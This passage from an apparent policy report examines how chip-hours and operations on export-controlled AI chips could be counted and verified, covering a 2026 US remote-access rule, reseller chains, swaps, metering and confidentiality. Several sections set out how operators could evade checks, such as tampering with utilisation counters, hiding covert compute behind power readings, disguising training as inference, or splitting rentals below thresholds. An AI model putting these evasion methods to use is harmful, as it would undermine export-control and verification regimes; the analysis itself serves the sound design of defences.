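A chip's speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) lists the manufacturers' peak figures. Nvidia's A100 peaks at 156 trillion operations per second in its 32-bit mode and 312 trillion in 16-bit. Nvidia's smaller L4 peaks at 30.3 trillion in 32-bit and 121 trillion in 16-bit, but AMD's MI210 reaches 181 trillion in both modes.

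If the flagged chips in the example switched to a number format with half as many bits and doubled their speed, while the unflagged chips stayed the same, the flagged share of operations would rise from 37.5% to 54.5%. The registry could bring the share back to 37.5% by multiplying each operation by its number of bits. But if the shorter numbers worked just as well for the job, the flagged chips would have contributed more, and the correction would understate their share.

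Utilisation changes the share too, because chips of different types rarely run equally efficiently:

| Utilisation of flagged chips | Utilisation of unflagged chips | Flagged share of operations |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 19.4% |

The flagged share of chip-hours is 60% in every row. Counting operations therefore requires measuring each chip's activity, and the operator controls most of the instruments. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) estimates utilisation from the chip's clock frequency and a built-in counter of how busy its matrix-multiplication units are. The estimate works for any numerical format and requires no changes to the customer's software, but the registry would still need to know the format to convert the estimate into a number of operations. The method also serves operators looking for wasted capacity, and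 an operator with something to hide might tamper with the counters.

### What the US remote-access rule counts

In January 2009, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even if it could not have bought the same chips.

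The US government began to close this gap in 2026. A January rule in the Federal Register set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. The buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The rule also caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the manufacturer ships to customers for use in the United States. In June, two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

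A much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It is meant to bring the treatment of remote access closer to existing controls on physical shipments, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

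"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes, so it already adjusts for precision. If the speeds in the mixed cluster are for 16-bit numbers, each older chip has a TPP of 16,000 and each newer one 40,000. It would then take 750 older chips or 300 newer ones to reach the threshold.

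TPP measures how fast chips are, not how long a customer uses them. A Chinese customer that used 700 of the older chips for a year would get about 6.1 million chip-hours without crossing the threshold, while one that used 800 for one day would cross it with only 19,200 chip-hours. A limit on capacity is easier to check than a limit on hours, because an auditor can compare it with the contract and the number of chips. But capacity is a poor guide to how much training a customer can do over a year.

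The rule also leaves little room for proportionality. Morrison Foerster explains that American chips remain covered after an operator combines them with foreign-made equipment, whatever their share. In the mixed cluster, all the conditions would still apply to the 6,000 flagged chips, and the operator could not exempt part of their work on the grounds that the other 4,000 chips are unflagged.

Morrison Foerster says some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals are contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the threshold could still change.

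### A rental chain from owner to tenant

Chips often pass through several contracts before anybody uses them. Suppose a Japanese leasing company owns 1,000 flagged chips of the older type, in a Malaysian data centre. The operator rents all of them to a reseller in Singapore for 30 days. The reseller rents 800 to a company with headquarters in Beijing and 200 to local firms. In an hour-based account, they might report the following:

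| Party | What it knows | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, Japan | Serial numbers, site and lease | 1,000 flagged chips leased to the operator |
| Operator, Malaysia | Which chips ran, when, and for which account | 720,000 flagged hours provided to the reseller |
| Reseller, Singapore | Names of its customers | 576,000 hours to the Beijing company, 144,000 to others |
| Tenant, Beijing | What the chips were doing | 576,000 hours used, and for what purpose |

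The operator could truthfully report that its only customer was Singaporean. The registry would learn of the Chinese tenant only if the reseller named it. The registry could use the operator's figure to check that the reseller had accounted for all 720,000 hours, but not that it had given the right names. The tenant could confirm the names, but it has little reason to answer questions from the American government.

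The 800 chips have a combined TPP of 12.8 million, so this rental would cross the threshold in the November rule. The words "direct or indirect" appear to cover access through a reseller, and the rule requires data centres to check who owns or controls their customers. If the reseller signed up the Beijing company a year after the chips arrived, the owner, the operator or whoever made the transfer would need a licence then. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

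The reseller could try to stay under the limit by renting 400 chips at each of two data centres. Morrison Foerster report that the limit also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads over a network. Two unconnected sites would each provide 6.4 million TPP and could stay below the limit.

Chains like this are a concern. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the Singapore company Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips.

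Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and the server manufacturers are not liable for what later buyers do unless they know that a reseller intends to divert the chips, although they may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are liable under American law, but investigators may need a foreign government's help to see their records. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate this method as moderately effective and fairly invasive, and nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. In the example, an auditor would have to visit both the operator and the reseller, because neither has the whole record.

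### Exchanges, double counting and negative balances

A flag swap for uranium involves two stocks that both exist on the day of the swap, whereas a swap of chip-hours has to cover the same period on both sides. Suppose an operator has 500 flagged chips at one site and 500 identical unflagged chips at another, and a customer that is not allowed to use flagged chips needs the first site next week. The operator could swap the two sites' flags for that week, and the supplier's conditions would still cover 84,000 chip-hours.

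If the operator could make the same exchange after the week was over, it could cover up a violation. For example, if a barred customer had used the flagged chips while an ordinary customer used the others, swapping the labels would make both records look correct. A registry should therefore follow the European rule for uranium swaps and accept only exchanges that the operator files in advance.

Double counting is a bigger risk for compute hours than for uranium because several companies report the same hours. In the rental chain, the operator provides 720,000 hours, the reseller sells them on and the tenants use them. Adding up all three sets of reports would give 2.16 million hours. The registry should count each hour as used only once, at the end of the chain, and treat the earlier entries as transfers. If two tenants share a chip for an hour, their shares should add up to no more than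 one hour.

The same operations can also appear in the history of several models. If a developer uses 10²⁴ operations to train a base model and adapts it into two products, each product depends on all 10²⁴, but the developer performed them only once. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor on each chip that attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computing went into it. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the start of training and add them up, provided that they also record where each operation came from. In principle, a receipt could include the chip's flag, so the auditor could calculate the flagged share of a model without relying on proportionality.

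A negative balance is more serious for compute hours than for uranium. A uranium plant can make up a shortfall with a later delivery, but a compute operator can't use spare hours in July to do work that a customer needed in June. In 30 days, the 4,000 unflagged chips in the mixed cluster can provide at most 2.88 million hours. If the operator sells 3.10 million hours as unflagged in those 30 days, either flagged chips supplied at least 220,000 of them or the operator sold hours it never delivered.

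This limit gives the registry something close to a physical check, because the number of chips determines the available hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the same idea. A data centre would keep a register of its chips' activities, let a verifier check it, and then show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run.

The answer again depends on the unit. Suppose a verifier has confirmed 6.7 million of the cluster's 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the remaining 500,000 could provide 7.2 × 10²³ operations on the older chips or 1.8 × 10²⁴ on the newer ones. If the agreement prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the verifier would need to know which chips those hours came from.

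### Electricity certificates as a working model

Electricity is also hard to store and impossible to trace once it enters the grid, but buyers and sellers already keep accounts of where it came from. A registry issues a certificate for each megawatt-hour that a wind or solar plant generates. Companies can trade the certificate separately from the electricity. When a company uses a certificate to back a claim about its own consumption, the registry cancels it so that nobody can use it again.

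These systems have usually matched generation and consumption over a year, which lets a company cover its electricity use on winter nights with certificates from summer afternoons. Hourly matching requires time-stamped certificates, which a company can use only for electricity it consumes in the same hour. EnergyTag, a non-profit, publishes a standard for such certificates. The EU's 2023 rules on hydrogen made with renewable electricity called for monthly matching at first and hourly matching from 2030.

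Compute accounts would have the same problem with long periods. Suppose a customer that is allowed to use only unflagged chips rents 8,000 chips in the mixed cluster from 1 p.m. to 2 p.m. and none from 2 p.m. to 3 p.m.

| | Unflagged hours available | Hours the customer used | Hours on flagged chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 p.m. to 2 p.m. | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 p.m. to 3 p.m. | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
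| **Two-hour balance** | **8,000** | **8,000** | **None apparent** |

The two-hour balance looks correct even though half the work ran on chips the customer was not allowed to use. A monthly balance could hide much more. But if the condition only limited flagged hours per month, hourly records would add cost with little benefit.

Certificates also show how a registry could prevent double counting. It could issue one entry for each hour on each flagged chip and cancel it when a tenant uses that hour. The 6,000 flagged chips would generate 4.32 million entries in 30 days. A database could easily handle that many, and the operator could group them by job.

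The comparison with renewable certificates is weaker on incentives and metering. Generators want to claim as many certificates as they can because certificates are valuable, whereas operators would want to report too few flagged hours because a flag brings restrictions. The registry would therefore have to calculate how many hours the flagged chips could have run and ask operators to account for any missing hours. Power plants also have meters that people outside the company read. Data centres have electricity meters too, but a megawatt-hour does not correspond to a fixed amount of computing.

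### What meters can verify

Baker and colleagues suggest counting chip-hours with electricity meters on the equipment that supplies power to each server, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. The meters could show whether a server was running, but counting its operations is harder because the energy used per operation can vary.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyses how an operator might exploit this variation. In simplified form, a chip's power draw is the energy per operation times the number of operations per second, plus overhead. Suppose, for illustration, that a meter shows 700 watts, of which 100 is overhead. At 0.6 trillionths of a joule per operation, the chip is performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator reduces the energy to 0.4 trillionths of a joule per operation, the chip can perform 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the same meter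 reading. The operator could then declare two-thirds of the work and hide the rest. The paper assumes that the operator controls the numerical format, the clock speed and the numbers being multiplied, all of which can affect the energy per operation. It also notes that a power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work took place.

Researchers have had more success in identifying the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. That figure excludes another 680 recordings in which the operator tried to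 disguise training as inference in four ways. The 97% result also comes from a single chip, so it doesn't show how accurate the method would be on a cluster of 10,000.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) also tests disguised work. Its test set contains 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as inference or as non-AI work, plus 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated programs. The method uses routine telemetry, so it does not slow the chip down. The paper contrasts this with WAVE, an earlier system that identified inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy but added 12 to 53 times the original running time. A verifier could use WAVE to check a small sample of jobs, but no cloud company could run it continuously.

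Measuring the power use of a whole data centre would need far fewer instruments. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how the power signals from many jobs would combine. Training repeats the same steps, so its power use has a regular rhythm, while inference requests spread their power over a wide range of frequencies. In the model, inference puts more power than training into the relevant frequencies, but its signal stands out from the background only about a tenth as much. Fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model, has a slower rhythm than training. The signals were simulated, and real data centres also have cooling systems, batteries and other equipment that could affect the readings.

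A classifier can help enforce a condition such as "no training on these chips", but it does not identify the tenant or the flag. It can also miscount. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might finish a workload in fewer chip-hours while giving it the same physical signature, then use the saved hours for something else.

Some conditions might not need precise metering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes restricting the data flowing in and out of a group of chips. The chips could still answer text requests, but they could not efficiently join a large training run with chips elsewhere. This would enforce a ban on large training runs better than a monthly report could, but it would also limit what customers could do with the chips for other purposes.

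### Keeping the tenants' work confidential

Cloud companies and their customers would have good reason to resist detailed accounts. A competitor could learn from a record of chip-hours when a company had started training a new model and roughly how large it was. To verify the operations, an inspector might also want to see the model, the data or the code. Some customers handle medical or government records that they cannot show to a foreign inspector.

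The operator could keep records of its jobs, and the verifier could have some of those jobs rerun in a secure data centre that both sides trust. The data centre would reveal only whether the results match. The two sides would have to agree on who built it and whose chips it uses, which could be difficult for the United States and China.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to stop an operator from changing its records before they are checked. A device at the edge of the data centre would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all data entering or leaving. The operator would keep the data and could later send it to a secure cluster, which would compare it with the hashes without showing it to the verifier. If the operator had altered anything, the hashes would not match.

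The device would have to capture all traffic without slowing it much. The operator would have to store the data for as long as it might need to prove compliance, which could be expensive for a busy cloud service. The method makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building only if inspectors also rule out hidden communication links, and even then it does not directly prevent the work.

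Some supplier conditions could be checked with much less information. If a supplier only wants to limit total flagged hours, the operator can report one figure a month and leave out the customers' names, as European uranium plants report the totals in a pool. The November rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so somebody has to see the names. The supplier could have an independent auditor check them and tell the government only about customers that needed a licence.
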